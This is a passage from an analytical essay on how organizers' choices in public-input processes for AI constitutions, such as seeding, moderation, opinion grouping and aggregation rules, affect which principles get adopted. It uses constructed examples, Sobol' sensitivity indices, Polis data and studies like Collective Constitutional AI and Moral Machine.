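- 3 aggregation rules (GAC, the lowest approval rate in any group, and overall approval)
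- 3 cutoffs

That makes 2 × 3 × 5 × 3 × 3 = 270 combinations. A statement with 85% approval in every group gets a GAC of about 0.72 with two groups but only 0.44 with five, so a fixed GAC cutoff would be much stricter in specifications with more groups. It is safer to define the cutoffs by rank, for example by keeping the top 60, 80 or 100 statements.

Also, only 198 of the 270 specifications are distinct, and the other 72 are duplicates. Overall approval ignores the groups, so its results are the same under all five groupings. It gives only 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 distinct specifications, while the two rules that use groups give 2 × 3 × 5 × 2 × 3 = 180.

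The copies affect any summary that counts specifications, such as a statement's inclusion frequency, which is the share of specifications in which it enters the final set. If a statement always enters under overall approval and never under the other two rules, its inclusion frequency is 90 out of 270 (33%) with the copies and 18 out of 198 (9%) without them. The gap arises because the copies cause each of the 18 distinct overall-approval analyses to be counted five times.

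Deleting the copies doesn't make the count neutral, though. Overall approval now has a weight of one eleventh because it has no groupings to vary, which is unrelated to its merit. An analyst who considers the three rules equally legitimate could give each a third of the weight, which would bring the figure back to 33%. Any single percentage depends on a weighting that someone has to choose and defend. It is clearer to report that the statement got in under all 18 specifications with overall approval and none of the 180 others.

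Near-duplicates cause the same problem, but a check for exact duplicates would miss them. For instance, two grouping methods may put 98% of participants in the same groups.

### Who decides what is defensible?

Besides reviewing the literature and consulting experts, Short and colleagues mention a third way to find defensible options, asking many analysts for their preferred approach. All three still require judgment. Reviewers choose which papers to include and may repeat a field's habits, and experts can agree merely because they trained in the same tradition. The literature on public input to AI is also thin, so a review would mostly find what a few organizations happened to do.

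Crowdsourcing at least prevents a single team from choosing all the alternatives. *Crowdsourcing Multiverse Analyses to Examine the Robustness of Research Findings* (Heyman, Pronizius and Buchanan, 2024) proposes a crowdsourced design as a remedy for selective multiverses and illustrates it with an international project on semantic priming, the tendency to recognize a word faster after seeing a related one. Outsiders can also vet the analysis paths after analysts propose them. In *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, at least five analysts independently reanalyzed a claim from each of 100 studies, and peers assessed whether the reanalyses were statistically appropriate.

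Experts are well placed to judge whether two ways of filling in missing votes are equally accurate, but they have no special authority on whether a chatbot rule should need the support of every opinion group or only of most people. Organizers could put that second question to the public.

In *Preventing Harmful Data Practices by using Participatory Input*, Simson, Draxler and colleagues (2025) took a similar approach to a different kind of AI system, a model that predicted whether people with low incomes in the United States had public health insurance. A government might use such a model to decide where to send information about coverage. The researchers asked members of the public to make eight decisions about how to build and test it.

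Four decisions concerned the model: which of nine racial and ethnic groups to include in the data, whether to use race and sex as inputs, how to process income, and whether to use a simple or a complex model. People could choose any combination of groups except none, which gives 511 options, so there were 511 × 4 × 4 × 2 = 16,352 possible models. The other four concerned the test:

- whether fairness should mean equal sensitivity or equal precision across groups (roughly, whether the model finds the uninsured equally well in every group, or is equally often right when it calls someone uninsured)
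- whether to compare all the groups or only the largest with everyone else
- which people to test the model on
- whether to test it on groups left out of its training data

These allow 48 ways to evaluate each model, or 784,896 combinations in total. Simson and colleagues computed all of them.

Simson and colleagues recruited unpaid participants, mainly through a website for music experiments where visitors also played a game of spotting AI-generated songs. The final sample had 534 sessions by 517 people from 69 countries, with 37% of sessions from the United States. The sample was not representative, and the researchers don't present it as such. For each question, fewer than 10% of participants said they didn't understand it, but many participants skipped questions, and the study did not test comprehension.

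About half the participants chose to include every racial and ethnic group, which was one of the 511 options. They split almost evenly between the two definitions of fairness. On the other three evaluation questions, the most popular answers were to compare all groups, test on the whole population and leave no group out of the test. Simson and colleagues fixed those three answers and kept both definitions of fairness. That left two of the 48 evaluations and, by this count, 32,704 of the 784,896 combinations, or about 4%.

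The public contributed less to that reduction than a reader might infer from the figure. Simson and colleagues already considered this evaluation strategy the sensible one, and the public's votes also favored it. All 16,352 models stayed in the analysis, and the votes only changed their weights. Each participant had one vote, which was divided among all the models that fit their answers. Simson and colleagues suggest that one could instead compute only the most popular models, but they don't report how many that would leave.

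Still, holding the evaluation constant had a large effect. Across the full multiverse, performance gaps between groups ranged from 0 to 1, the widest range possible, and much of the extreme variation came from how the models were tested. The most popular model also came close to the best available tradeoff between accuracy and fairness. In *Re-Evaluating the Machine Learning Pipeline to Improve Fairness and Reliability*, a doctoral thesis that includes the study, Simson (2026) judged public input particularly effective at preventing developers from leaving out populations. But the second most popular answer to the question about groups was to use data only from White people.

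### The regress objection

One difficulty with asking the public which analyses to allow is that the consultation has design choices of its own. Its organizers decide whom to ask, which options to list, how to explain them and how to combine the answers. A critic could demand a multiverse analysis of the consultation, then ask who decided what belonged in that analysis, and so on without end.

The critic can cite parts of the study itself. Simson and colleagues suspect that their introduction encouraged the White-only answer, because it mentioned that leaving out small groups can protect privacy or simplify the analysis. Participants in the United States were more likely than others to include White people's data, so the mix of countries could affect the outcome too. Simson and colleagues also acknowledge that they could have combined the votes in other ways, and that a majority vote can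 reinforce existing inequalities in power. However, showing a random subset of participants the size of each racial and ethnic group made little difference to their choices.

Simson and colleagues suggest letting the public rule options out and leaving developers to choose among the rest. An option that 90% of participants find unacceptable will fail under almost any way of combining the votes, whereas the winner among several popular options may depend on the method. But a large majority could also rule out the option that protects a small group. Simson and colleagues warn about this "tyranny of the majority" and want developers to keep thinking critically.

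Organizers can also choose the method for combining answers in advance and tell participants what it is, as Simson and colleagues recommend. This prevents organizers from picking a method after seeing which options it would admit, though it doesn't make the method right. Where the public is divided, organizers can keep both options in the analysis, as Simson and colleagues did with the definitions of fairness.

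In practice, the regress may also end fairly soon. A choice about the consultation matters only if it changes which analyses are allowed and those analyses change the final list of principles. Organizers can check part of this by combining the stored answers in several ways. If every method allows the same analyses, there is little reason to argue about which method to use. Testing a different introduction or sample would require a new consultation.

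The objection applies just as much to experts, since someone has to choose the experts and write their questions. It also applies to organizers who decide alone, and nobody outside can see how they did it. This favors an open procedure over a private one, but it doesn't show that the public should decide everything. Organizers could ask the public in one sentence whether a rule that most people want should be dropped because a smaller group rejects it. The options for handling missing votes would be much harder to explain, and testing them on hidden votes would probably give a better answer than a poll.

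## How can the analysis be run on a set of publicly chosen principles?

In the hurricane study, each of the 1,728 specifications produced one number, so the results could be sorted from lowest to highest. In a public-input process, each specification produces a list of statements, and there is no natural way to rank the lists. The analyst first has to choose what to measure about each list, because the same process can look stable on one measure and unstable on another.

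### What to record

Inclusion frequency describes a single statement, so it suits a participant who wants to know what happened to a particular proposal, but it doesn't show near misses. A statement that always finishes one place below the cutoff has a frequency of zero, as does one that always comes last. Recording each statement's rank distinguishes the two, though ranks need careful interpretation when moderation varies, because deleting a statement moves every statement below it up a place.

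An analyst can compare whole lists using Jaccard overlap, which is the number of statements in both lists divided by the number in at least one. Two lists of 75 principles that share 70 have an overlap of 70/80, or 0.875. The measure counts only exact matches, so if one list has a principle about honesty and the other has one about truthfulness, they count as different even though they mean nearly the same thing. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026), which is about inferring principles from people's choices between AI responses, compares ways of selecting principles from a pool of candidates. Taking the candidates with the best individual scores tends to produce lists with several very similar principles.

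Someone therefore has to match statements by meaning. Huang and colleagues did this to compare the public's constitution with Anthropic's. They tagged each principle with a one- or two-word summary and found roughly 50% overlap in concepts. That figure could serve as a benchmark. If two defensible analyses of the same votes produced principles that overlapped no more than that, the organizers' choices would matter about as much as the decision to ask the public instead of using the company's list.

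Another option is to score the list as a whole. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) includes a consensus measure that takes each selected opinion's lowest approval in any political group, then uses the highest of these figures as the list's score. Two lists can get the same score even if they share few statements. Organizers who mainly want at least one principle that every group accepts might be satisfied with either list.

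All of these measures need only stored votes and little computation. Jessica Hullman (2026), in *What a multiverse good for anyway?*, notes that an AI agent can already build a multiverse from a published paper with little effort.

### Measuring what the model does

The list is meant to change how an AI system behaves, so the most relevant outcome is the behavior of a model trained on it. Differences between lists don't reliably predict differences in behavior. In *C3AI*, Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues (2025) cut an existing constitution from 58 principles to 15 and trained a model on the short version. The Jaccard overlap between the two constitutions is only 15/58, or 0.26, but the model still performed strongly on safety tests and kept its reasoning and math abilities.

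Wording may affect behavior even when two lists contain the same ideas. Kyrychenko and colleagues found that positively framed principles, such as choosing the "most reliable" response, matched human preferences better than negatively framed ones, such as choosing the "least unreliable". But the models they trained followed the negatively framed principles better. An analyst who matches principles by meaning would treat the two wordings as the same principle.

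Some behaviors also respond more than others to a change in constitution. *MedConstBench* (2026) scored ten models on medical ethics under four constitutions. Scores for beneficence, or acting for the patient's good, were already high and barely changed, while scores for autonomy and justice started lower and changed the most. Including or excluding a disputed principle about beneficence might therefore make little practical difference.

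The drawback is that the 198 distinct specifications in the earlier constructed example could require training 198 models. The number could be several times higher, because training involves randomness and one run per list can't show how much of a difference is due to chance. Huang and colleagues trained their two models with the same random seeds, which made the comparison fairer but didn't measure the variation due to chance. They also had no direct way to measure how closely a model follows its constitution.

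Many specifications may produce the same list of principles, so an analyst can reduce the computation needed by training only on distinct lists. The analyst may also be able to postpone training by first having the grader model from Constitutional AI apply every list to the same pairs of responses, then counting how often its picks differ between lists. Two lists that almost always lead to the same picks should produce similar models, though only training would confirm it.

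Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) made a comparison of this kind at OpenAI in *CoVal*. About 1,000 people from 19 countries rated criteria for good responses to particular prompts, and could write their own. The researchers turned the ratings into two rubrics for each prompt, a full one with 15.4 criteria on average and a core one with at most four. On pairs of new responses, the two rubrics agreed on which was better roughly 90% of the time, which is high for rubrics of such different lengths. But the test used only three responses per prompt, and two were rewrites of the third, so the figure may not hold for responses that differ more widely.

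### A constructed example

Published studies of public input vary individual steps but do not run a full multiverse analysis. *It Takes Three to Converse* (2026) recomputed the opinion groups in 112 Polis conversations and got the same number of groups as Polis in 70 of them. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* varied the selection rule. Hitzig and colleagues compared two rubrics and left for future work the sensitivity analyses of how they built them.

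*Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lays out the assumptions behind a language model's answer to an open-ended question and lets the user change them. Some of the study's 15 participants used it to write specifications for how an AI should answer controversial or risky requests. Although the paper uses the word "multiverse", the study was not about combining many people's votes into one list.

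In an invented example, 60% of participants belong to bloc P, 30% to Q and 10% to R. They all vote on four statements, and the organizers will adopt two.

| Statement | P (60) | Q (30) | R (10) | Overall support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.850 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.800 |
| C | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.868 |
| D | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.500 |

The organizers must decide whether to keep statement C, which a moderator might remove because it seems technically infeasible, and whether to rank the remaining statements by overall support or by group-aware consensus (GAC), the product of the groups' agreement rates. GAC also requires them to choose the groups. Q votes like R on statement C but is closer to P on statement A, so an analyst could defend putting Q with either bloc or leaving all three separate.

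The grouping matters a great deal for A. If Q and R form one group, agreement in that group is (30 × 0.80 + 10 × 0.40) / 40 = 0.70, and A's GAC is 0.95 × 0.70 = 0.665. If P and Q form one group, agreement there is 0.90, but R stands alone at 0.40 and the GAC falls to 0.36. (These figures leave out the small correction that Polis makes for statements with few votes.)

| Statement C | Ranking rule | A | B | C | D | Adopted |
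|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | Overall support | 0.850 | 0.800 | 0.868 | 0.500 | C, A |
| Kept | GAC, groups P and QR | 0.665 | 0.640 | 0.686 | 0.250 | C, A |
| Kept | GAC, groups PQ and R | 0.360 | 0.640 | 0.621 | 0.250 | B, C |
| Kept | GAC, groups P, Q and R | 0.304 | 0.512 | 0.480 | 0.125 | B, C |
| Removed | Overall support | 0.850 | 0.800 | – | 0.500 | A, B |
| Removed | GAC, groups P and QR | 0.665 | 0.640 | – | 0.250 | A, B |
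| Removed | GAC, groups PQ and R | 0.360 | 0.640 | – | 0.250 | B, A |
| Removed | GAC, groups P, Q and R | 0.304 | 0.512 | – | 0.125 | B, A |

A and B each get in under six of the eight specifications, C under four, and D under none. C was available in only four specifications and got in under all of them. It never lost a vote count, and its 50% inclusion frequency reflects only what the moderator did. An analyst should therefore report how many specifications each statement was available in and how many of those it got in under. These figures are four and four for C, and eight and six for A. If the analyst reported only inclusion frequency, C would look less secure than A or B, and readers would take it for a proposal that divided the participants.

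A and B have the same inclusion frequency, but B's rank varies more when C is available. A moves only between second and third place, while B moves between first and third. A beats B by just 0.025 with groups P and QR, but loses to B by 0.28 with groups PQ and R.

The eight specifications produce only three distinct lists, so the organizers could test all of them by training three models. Any two lists share one of the three statements they contain between them, a Jaccard overlap of 0.33. Yet the lists {A, B} and {B, C} both score 0.80 on the consensus measure described above, because both contain B.

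A's frequency of 75% also depends on how many versions of GAC the analyst includes. Without the three-group version, A would be selected under five of six specifications, or 83%.

### Which choice is responsible?

Global sensitivity analysis divides the variation in a result among the choices that produce it. For statement A, the result Y is 1 when A gets in and 0 when it doesn't. Y averages 0.75 over the eight specifications, so its variance is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875.

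Two quantities describe the influence of a choice *i*. The first-order share measures how far the average result moves when the analyst changes that choice, averaging over all the others:

First-order share = Var(E[Y | choice i]) / Var(Y)

The total-effect share measures how much the result still varies, on average, when every other choice is fixed:

Total-effect share = E[Var(Y | all choices except i)] / Var(Y)

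Statisticians call these Sobol' indices. The total effect includes every interaction involving the choice, so a total effect larger than the first-order share means the choice interacts with others, as *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice* (2025) explains.

In the example, A gets in half the time when C is kept and always when C is removed. The variance of those two averages, 0.5 and 1, is 0.0625, so pruning accounts for one third of the total variance of 0.1875. The averages for the four combinations of ranking rule and grouping are 1, 1, 0.5 and 0.5. Their variance is also 0.0625, so the choice of combination accounts for another third.

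The last third comes from the interaction between pruning and the choice of rule and grouping. R dislikes A, so A falls to third place whenever R counts as a separate group. A then misses out if B and C take both places, but still gets a place if the moderator has removed C. Removing C therefore changes A's outcome under two rules and has no effect under the other two. The variance from pruning is 0.25 under the first two rules and 0 under the others, an average of 0.125, so the total-effect share of pruning is two thirds. The share for rule and grouping is also two thirds. The two shares add up to more than 1 because both include the interaction.

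Such interactions are likely whenever the organizers adopt a fixed number of statements, because including one statement can then exclude another. If the cutoff were a fixed score, say 0.6, A would pass or fail under each rule regardless of C, and pruning would explain none of the variation. (In practice, removing a statement could still slightly affect the others by changing how the algorithm groups people.) Collective Constitutional AI took the top-ranked statements until it had 95 ideas, so these interactions could occur there.

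The example treats rule and grouping as one choice because overall support doesn't use groups. *Pinpointing Pivot Points* (Rewolinski, Simson and colleagues, 2026) suggests an alternative for choices that apply only in some specifications, which is to calculate a choice's importance from those specifications alone and report what proportion of the multiverse they make up. In the example, six of the eight specifications use GAC. Among these six, grouping has a first-order share of one quarter and a total-effect share of one half for statement A.

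The same method can cover the whole list. *Sensitivity indices for multivariate outputs* (2013) extends Sobol' indices to results with several components, and a list can be treated as one by scoring each statement 1 if it is included and 0 if it is not. The variances for A, B, C and D add up to 0.625. Pruning alone explains 60% of this total, rule and grouping together explain 20%, and their interaction with pruning explains 20%. Two thirds of pruning's share, however, only reflects C disappearing when the moderator removes it. If C is left out of the sum, all three shares return to one third.

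### Why one change at a time is not enough

Suppose the organizers removed C, ranked the rest by overall support and adopted A and B. To check whether A's place is secure, they restore C and still rank by overall support, and A stays in. They then remove C again and rank by each of the three versions of GAC, and A stays in every time. But A drops out if they restore C and also treat R as a separate group.

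If they had started by keeping C and using overall support, changing only the rule would have revealed the problem. So whether such checks detect a weakness can depend on which analysis came first. Ganslmeier and Vlandas (2025) observe in *Estimating the extent and sources of model uncertainty in political science* that most available sensitivity analyses consider only a few modeling choices, most often which control variables to include, without varying other important choices at the same time.

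Interactions can be much larger than in the example. *Global Sensitivity Analysis Unveils the Hidden Universe of Uncertainty in Multiverse Studies* (Saltelli, Lachi and colleagues, 2025) revisited a project in which 73 teams used the same data to test whether immigration reduces support for social policy. The original project could attribute only 5% of the variation in results to the teams' methodological choices. Saltelli and colleagues turned those choices into 14 variables, which gave 2.7 million possible models, and ran a sample of them. The separate effects of two choices, which countries to include and how to measure policy support, explained about 30% of the variation. Interactions explained the other 70%, mostly interactions among three or more choices.

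The teams' estimates ranged from −0.57 to 1.30, while those in the simulation ranged from about −2 to 4. Saltelli and colleagues take the wider range as a sign that they explored the possibilities more fully. The range could also be wider because freely combining the options produced models that no team would have defended. In that case, some of the interactions come from analyses that don't belong in the multiverse.

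Many analysts instead look for the important choices by fitting a regression that predicts the result from the choices and reading the coefficients. Rewolinski and colleagues use an invented example to show how this can fail. It has three choices with two options each. Switching either of the first two always changes a model's accuracy by 5 percentage points, up or down depending on the other. Switching the third changes accuracy by 4 points, always in the same direction. A regression without interaction terms gives the first two choices an importance of zero. Several measures based on random forests, a more flexible kind of model, also wrongly rank the third choice as the most important.

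Their alternative is to compare specifications that are identical except for one choice, measure how much the results differ, and average over all such sets. If variance is the measure, this gives the Sobol' indices. The method doesn't require a fitted model because the analyst has already computed every result. Whether the analyst uses regression or this direct method also matters for real data. A regression explained 82% of the variation in the fertility multiverse, but only 49% in the hurricane one. In the fertility data, the direct method ranked the classification of relationships first and the definition of fertile days a very close second. The effect of relationship classification was mostly independent of the other choices, while about a third of the effect of the fertile-day definition came through interactions.

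### Separating the sample from the analysis

To find out how much the results would also vary with different people, an analyst can run a bootstrap within each specification:

1. Resample the participants, keeping each person's votes together.
2. Run every specification on this sample, including the clustering if an algorithm forms the groups.
3. Repeat this many times, for example 1,000.
4. For each specification *s*, record p(s), the share of samples in which the statement gets in.

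The total variance then splits into two parts:

Var(Y) = Var[p(s)] + mean of p(s) × (1 − p(s))

The first part is the variation between specifications, which comes from choices made in the analysis, and the second is the variation within them, which comes from the sample.

Suppose the example had 1,000 participants and their votes on different statements were independent within each bloc. With the groups held fixed, an approximate calculation gives these results for A:

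| Ranking rule | A gets in, C kept | A gets in, C removed |
|---|---|---|
| Overall support | nearly 100% | 100% |
| GAC, groups P and QR | 80% | 100% |
| GAC, groups PQ and R | 0% | 98% |
| GAC, groups P, Q and R | 0% | 100% |

The variance between specifications is about 0.178, and the average variance within them is about 0.023. The analytic choices therefore account for roughly 89% of the total variance and the sample for 11%. With 10,000 participants, the sample's share would fall below 1%, but A would still be included under some rules and not others. Recruiting more people makes each specification's result more precise but doesn't help the organizers choose among specifications.

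Klau, Hoffmann and colleagues (2020), in *Examining the robustness of observational associations to model, measurement and sampling uncertainty*, found something similar in epidemiology. Using a US health survey, they estimated how characteristics such as diabetes relate to mortality. They ran 8,192 models with different control variables, and also ran one model on 1,000 random halves of the data. In simulations with up to 200,000 people, the variation between models remained too large to ignore.

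Because Klau and colleagues resampled for only one favored model, they couldn't see whether some models were more sensitive to the sample than others. In the table above, A is almost certain to keep its place under overall support but would lose it in one sample out of five with groups P and QR. An analyst who resampled only under overall support would miss this. *Multichoice Modeling* (2026) puts choices and other sources of uncertainty into a single sensitivity analysis, and the draw of participants could be one of those sources. The draw's total-effect share for A would be the 11% calculated above.

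The choice of what to resample also matters. Hitzig and colleagues calculated confidence intervals for their scores for OpenAI's models by resampling conversations. Those intervals indicate how the scores might change with other prompts, but not with other participants.

Resampling participants underestimates how much the constitution in Collective Constitutional AI could have changed. Different participants would also have proposed different statements, but resampling can only reuse the stored ones.

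### What would "no effect" mean?

The joint test for a specification curve relies on shuffled data. The organizers could shuffle several things in a list of principles, but no shuffle would let them answer their question.

An analyst could shuffle each person's votes among the statements that person saw, to simulate data in which all statements are equally popular. The real data would almost certainly look different, but that would only confirm the undisputed point that people prefer some rules to others.

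The analyst could instead shuffle people among the opinion groups to simulate groups that don't disagree. This would address a more interesting question, but the test is partly circular. The algorithm grouped people who voted alike, so the groups will differ more than random ones even if the population has no real divisions. For a fair comparison, the analyst would have to rerun the clustering on each simulated dataset. That would test whether the groups are real, but the organizers could still disagree about whether each group should have an equal say.

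The organizers want to know whether they would have adopted the same principles under other defensible choices. If two specifications produce different lists, that is enough to show that the choices matter, without a significance test. The organizers have to decide for themselves how much variation is acceptable, preferably before they see the results. They might, for instance, call a principle secure only if it is adopted under every specification in which it is available. In the example, only statement C would qualify.

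## How much do the supply and pruning of options change the result?

In the constructed example, statement C won a place whenever participants could vote on it, so only a moderator could keep it out. Real cases are harder to judge because organizers usually run a process once, with one set of seeds and one moderation policy. The best record of organizers' choices comes from Lodewijk Gelauff, who collected data from 271 Polis conversations and analyzed 119 of them closely in *It Takes Three to Converse*. These conversations differ in topic, public and organizer, so differences in their results may have causes other than seeding or moderation.

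### From submission to approval

Organizers wrote a median of 23 seed statements before opening a conversation, about as many as the 21 in Collective Constitutional AI. In the median conversation, the seeds made up 17.6% of all statements by the end, compared with less than 8% of the statements that passed moderation in Collective Constitutional AI.

Among statements with at least seven votes from people other than the author, a majority agreed with 70.1% of the opening seeds and 84.2% of the approved participant statements. This gap doesn't show that organizers misjudge the public, because some include contentious seeds on purpose, as Collective Constitutional AI did. The comparison is also uneven, since participants' statements had passed moderation and organizers don't normally reject their own. Gelauff adds that participants who have read many agreeable statements may feel some pressure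 to write agreeable ones.

Under strict moderation, other participants see a new statement only after the organizers approve it. Under permissive moderation it appears at once, and the organizers can remove it later. Of the 115 conversations with a known setting, 59 were strict. Gelauff also separated conversations in which people tended to vote on nearly everything available from open-ended ones with far more statements than most people would ever see:

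| | Limited sets | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 48 | 64 |
| Statements in the median conversation | 85 | 208 |
| Participant statements rejected, all conversations pooled | 48.3% | 44.8% |
| Participant statements rejected, median conversation | 14.0% | 30.1% |
| Share of available statements the median participant voted on | 93% | 15% |
| Votes by the median participant in a first session | 33 | 27 |

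The two rejection rates differ so much because a few very large conversations dominate the pooled figures. Collective Constitutional AI excluded about three quarters of the submitted statements, a larger share than either rate.

Stored votes usually can't show what a more permissive moderator would have changed, but Polis data are a partial exception because the exported file keeps votes on statements that organizers later removed. Gelauff found about 181,000 such votes, of which 89% were real and the rest were automatic votes that Polis casts for a statement's author. He compared 1,212 rejected statements that had at least ten votes with other statements from the same conversations. Agreement was 9.3 percentage points lower for the rejected statements, mostly because more people passed, and disagreement was not significantly higher.

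Moderators therefore seem to have removed statements that people found unclear or irrelevant more often than statements that people opposed. Few of the removed statements would have ranked high on group-aware consensus (GAC), because a pass lowers the score as much as a disagreement does. This is weak evidence that pruning did not change the result much. But these statements stayed up long enough to collect ten votes, and moderators may have used quite different criteria for statements they removed sooner or never approved.

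A statement can also lose its votes when organizers reword it. Polis doesn't let them edit statements, so they have to reject the original and post a new version, which starts with no votes. Organizers added statements after the opening in 61% of conversations. Of these additions, 9.8% closely resembled a statement that a participant had already submitted, while 0.2% resembled one that a participant submitted later. Many of the earlier matches are probably corrected versions, though the data don't show which statement replaced which.

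### Which statements people see

Participants in Collective Constitutional AI could stop after 40 votes, and the average person voted on only 12 to 14% of the 275 statements, which is typical of an open-ended conversation. The median first session lasted 226 seconds both in open-ended conversations and in those with a limited set of statements, so admitting more statements mostly spreads people's votes more thinly. People given limited sets cast slightly more votes, perhaps because they could see the end. Across all the conversations, though, 10% more statements went along with about 2% more votes per person, which is far too small an increase to keep the number of votes per statement constant.

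Polis therefore has to choose which statements to show each person. It draws them at random, but gives some a better chance than others. Gelauff took the formula from the source code:

a = (A + 1) / (S + 2)

p = (P + 1) / (S + 2)

importance = (1 − p) × (E + 1) × a

priority = [importance × (1 + 8 × 2^(−S/5))]²

A is the number of agree votes on the statement, P the number of passes and S the total number of votes. E measures how far the statement lies from the center of Polis's map of people's opinions, and is larger for statements that separate the groups. The last factor favors new statements, starting at 9 and falling to 3 after ten votes and 2 after fifteen.

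The formula gives much higher priority to statements that people agree with. If two statements have the same E and ten votes each, one with ten agreements has 121 times the priority of one with ten disagreements. Most real differences are smaller. With 20 votes each, a statement with 17 agreements and three disagreements has 2.7 times the priority of one with ten of each.

Early passes lower a statement's priority even more. With equal E, a statement that starts with three passes has 1/256 of the priority of one that starts with three agreements. It also has about 1/80 of the priority of a statement nobody has voted on yet. Three confused people can therefore make a proposal much less likely to be shown, even if most others would have liked it.

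A statement that is shown less often gets fewer votes. This doesn't directly change the share of people who agree with it, but Polis's correction for small numbers pulls the estimated share closer to one half. Suppose 90% of each of two groups agree with a statement. With ten votes per group, the estimated probability of agreement is 10/12 in each group and the GAC is 0.69. With 100 votes per group, the estimate is 91/102 in each group and the GAC is 0.80. Only the second GAC would have cleared the 0.723 cutoff in Collective Constitutional AI, although the same share of people agree in both cases.

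From March 2025 to July 2026, a programming error made Polis ignore these priorities and give every statement about the same chance of being shown. Gelauff notes that this could serve as a natural experiment. For example, if the weighting partly explains why people agree less with seeds than with participants' statements, the gap should be different in conversations from that period. He has not run the comparison. An analyst would first need to establish which conversations the error affected, because many organizations run their own copies of the software. Conversations before and during the error may also differ in topic and in who took part.

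A cleaner test might use only conversations from the period of the error. The analyst could delete votes at random to imitate the weighted display, then measure how much the ranking changes. This would compare two display policies on the same people and statements, but it couldn't show what participants would have written after seeing a different selection of statements.

### The seeds in Collective Constitutional AI

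Huang and colleagues doubted that their seed statements had made a material difference, and the lists in their appendix allow a rough check of the seeds' direct contribution. Judging by the wording, nine of the 21 seeds (43%) reached the final constitution, alone or merged with other statements. Slightly under half of all 275 statements scored above the cutoff, so the seeds had no obvious advantage.

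The kind of seed mattered more. None of the eight seeds the organizers had tagged as potentially controversial reached the public constitution, but five of the seven based on Anthropic's own constitution did. This must account for some of the overlap between the two constitutions.

In five of the nine cases, the organizers merged the seed with participants' statements that expressed much the same idea. For instance, they merged the seed about universal human equality with "Everyone should be treated equally well." These five ideas would probably have been included without the seeds. The other four seeds were not merged with any such statement. They concern threats and aggression, torture and slavery, a list of human rights, and giving information without being confident of it. Deleting the seeds would therefore directly remove about four of the 75 principles and let the next statements in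 the ranking move up.

Even four may be too many, because moderators removed duplicates while the vote was running. If a participant proposed a rule against aggression, moderators might have removed it because a seed already covered it. Without the seed, the participant's version might have taken its place.

This check supports Huang and colleagues on direct contributions, but seeds also serve as examples. At the start only the 21 seeds were available. Participants normally had to cast 30 votes before adding a statement, so the first people to add one had to vote on every seed. Later participants then read their statements. The confusion in the pilots without seeds also suggests that seeds affect what people write.

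Organizers could test whether a different set of 21 seeds would have led to a different constitution by randomly assigning participants to separate conversations with different seeds and comparing the final lists. At least two conversations should share the same seeds, to show how much the lists differ by chance.

### An added option that reversed a verdict

Researchers have run an experiment of this kind on the options in a survey about self-driving cars. The survey followed the Moral Machine experiment, a website that showed visitors unavoidable accidents and asked which of two parties the car should kill. The site collected about 40 million decisions from 2.3 million people, who on the whole spared the young over the old, women over men, and high-status people over low-status people. Visitors could not answer that a car should ignore such traits.

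Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, randomly assigned 2,352 people in the United States and Britain to one of two versions of a survey. One version offered two choices, such as killing men to save women or killing women to save men. The other added a third, treating the lives of both equally. In the two-choice version, 87.7% of people saved women, but 97.9% chose equal treatment when it was offered. Because assignment was random, the extra option probably caused the change. An organizer who had run only the first version would have reported that the public wants cars to favor women.

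Awad, who led the Moral Machine experiment, and his colleagues objected in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* that the first two options contained the word "kill" and the third did not. An equally accurate third option would have the car "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people", which sounds much less attractive. Bigman and Gray had tested a more neutral wording in a second study, where the car decides whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Support for equal treatment was 16 to 27 points lower on half of the questions, though the second study also used a different sample, so wording may not explain the whole drop. On gender, 92.6% still chose equal treatment, so that reversal held even with the more neutral wording.

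The result for age is less certain. About 80% of people in Bigman and Gray's first study wanted cars to treat children and elderly people equally. But the Moral Machine website had also offered visitors sliders to state their preferences directly, with equal treatment at the midpoint. Among 585,531 users, the most common answer on age was to favor the young, while on gender and social status it was equal treatment. Each slider started near the preference implied by the user's earlier choices, which may have kept some answers away from the middle. So for age, the public's apparent view depended on both whether and how researchers offered the equal option.

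"Equally" also doesn't specify what the car should do. *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles* (Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman, 2025) replaced it with three more specific rules: choose at random, alternate between staying on course and swerving, or take no action. All three ignore personal traits, but they can lead to different deaths. If the car is heading toward a woman and could swerve into a man, taking no action kills the woman, while a random choice gives each the same chance of survival. Participants again mostly preferred an impartial rule, and they found taking no action the most attractive. An organizer who adds only "treat equally" would learn that people want impartiality, but not which impartial rule they want the car to follow.

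Polis is less exposed to this problem because people vote on each statement separately. Someone who dislikes both "save women" and "save men" can disagree with both, and low scores would keep both off the list. But the rule this person wants can get onto the list only if somebody writes it and a moderator approves it.

### Near-duplicate options

Adding an option can change the result even if it nearly duplicates an existing one. In a hypothetical example, 100 people each choose the most important rule for a chatbot. Honesty gets 55 votes and privacy 45, so honesty wins. If the list contains both "tell the truth" and "do not lie", the 55 honesty votes might split 30 to 25, and privacy would win with 45.

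Instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first choices, fixes this particular problem. It eliminates "do not lie" first and transfers those 25 votes to "tell the truth" if that is the voters' second choice.

Under other rules, a duplicate can help the option it copies. In the Borda count, people rank the options, and each option gets a point for every option ranked below it. Suppose 60 people prefer X to Y and 40 prefer Y to X, so X wins by 60 points to 40. Then someone adds a slightly worse copy of Y, which everyone ranks just below Y. X now gets 60 × 2 = 120 points, and Y gets 60 × 1 + 40 × 2 = 140. Y wins, although 60% of people still prefer X to Y.

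This matters for AI because the usual way of training models on people's comparisons between responses implicitly uses the Borda count, as *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency* (2025) notes. It is also easy to make near-copies of a response by changing it slightly. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) contrasts this with a group choosing where to have dinner, where near-copies are rare unless someone lists the floors of a restaurant separately.

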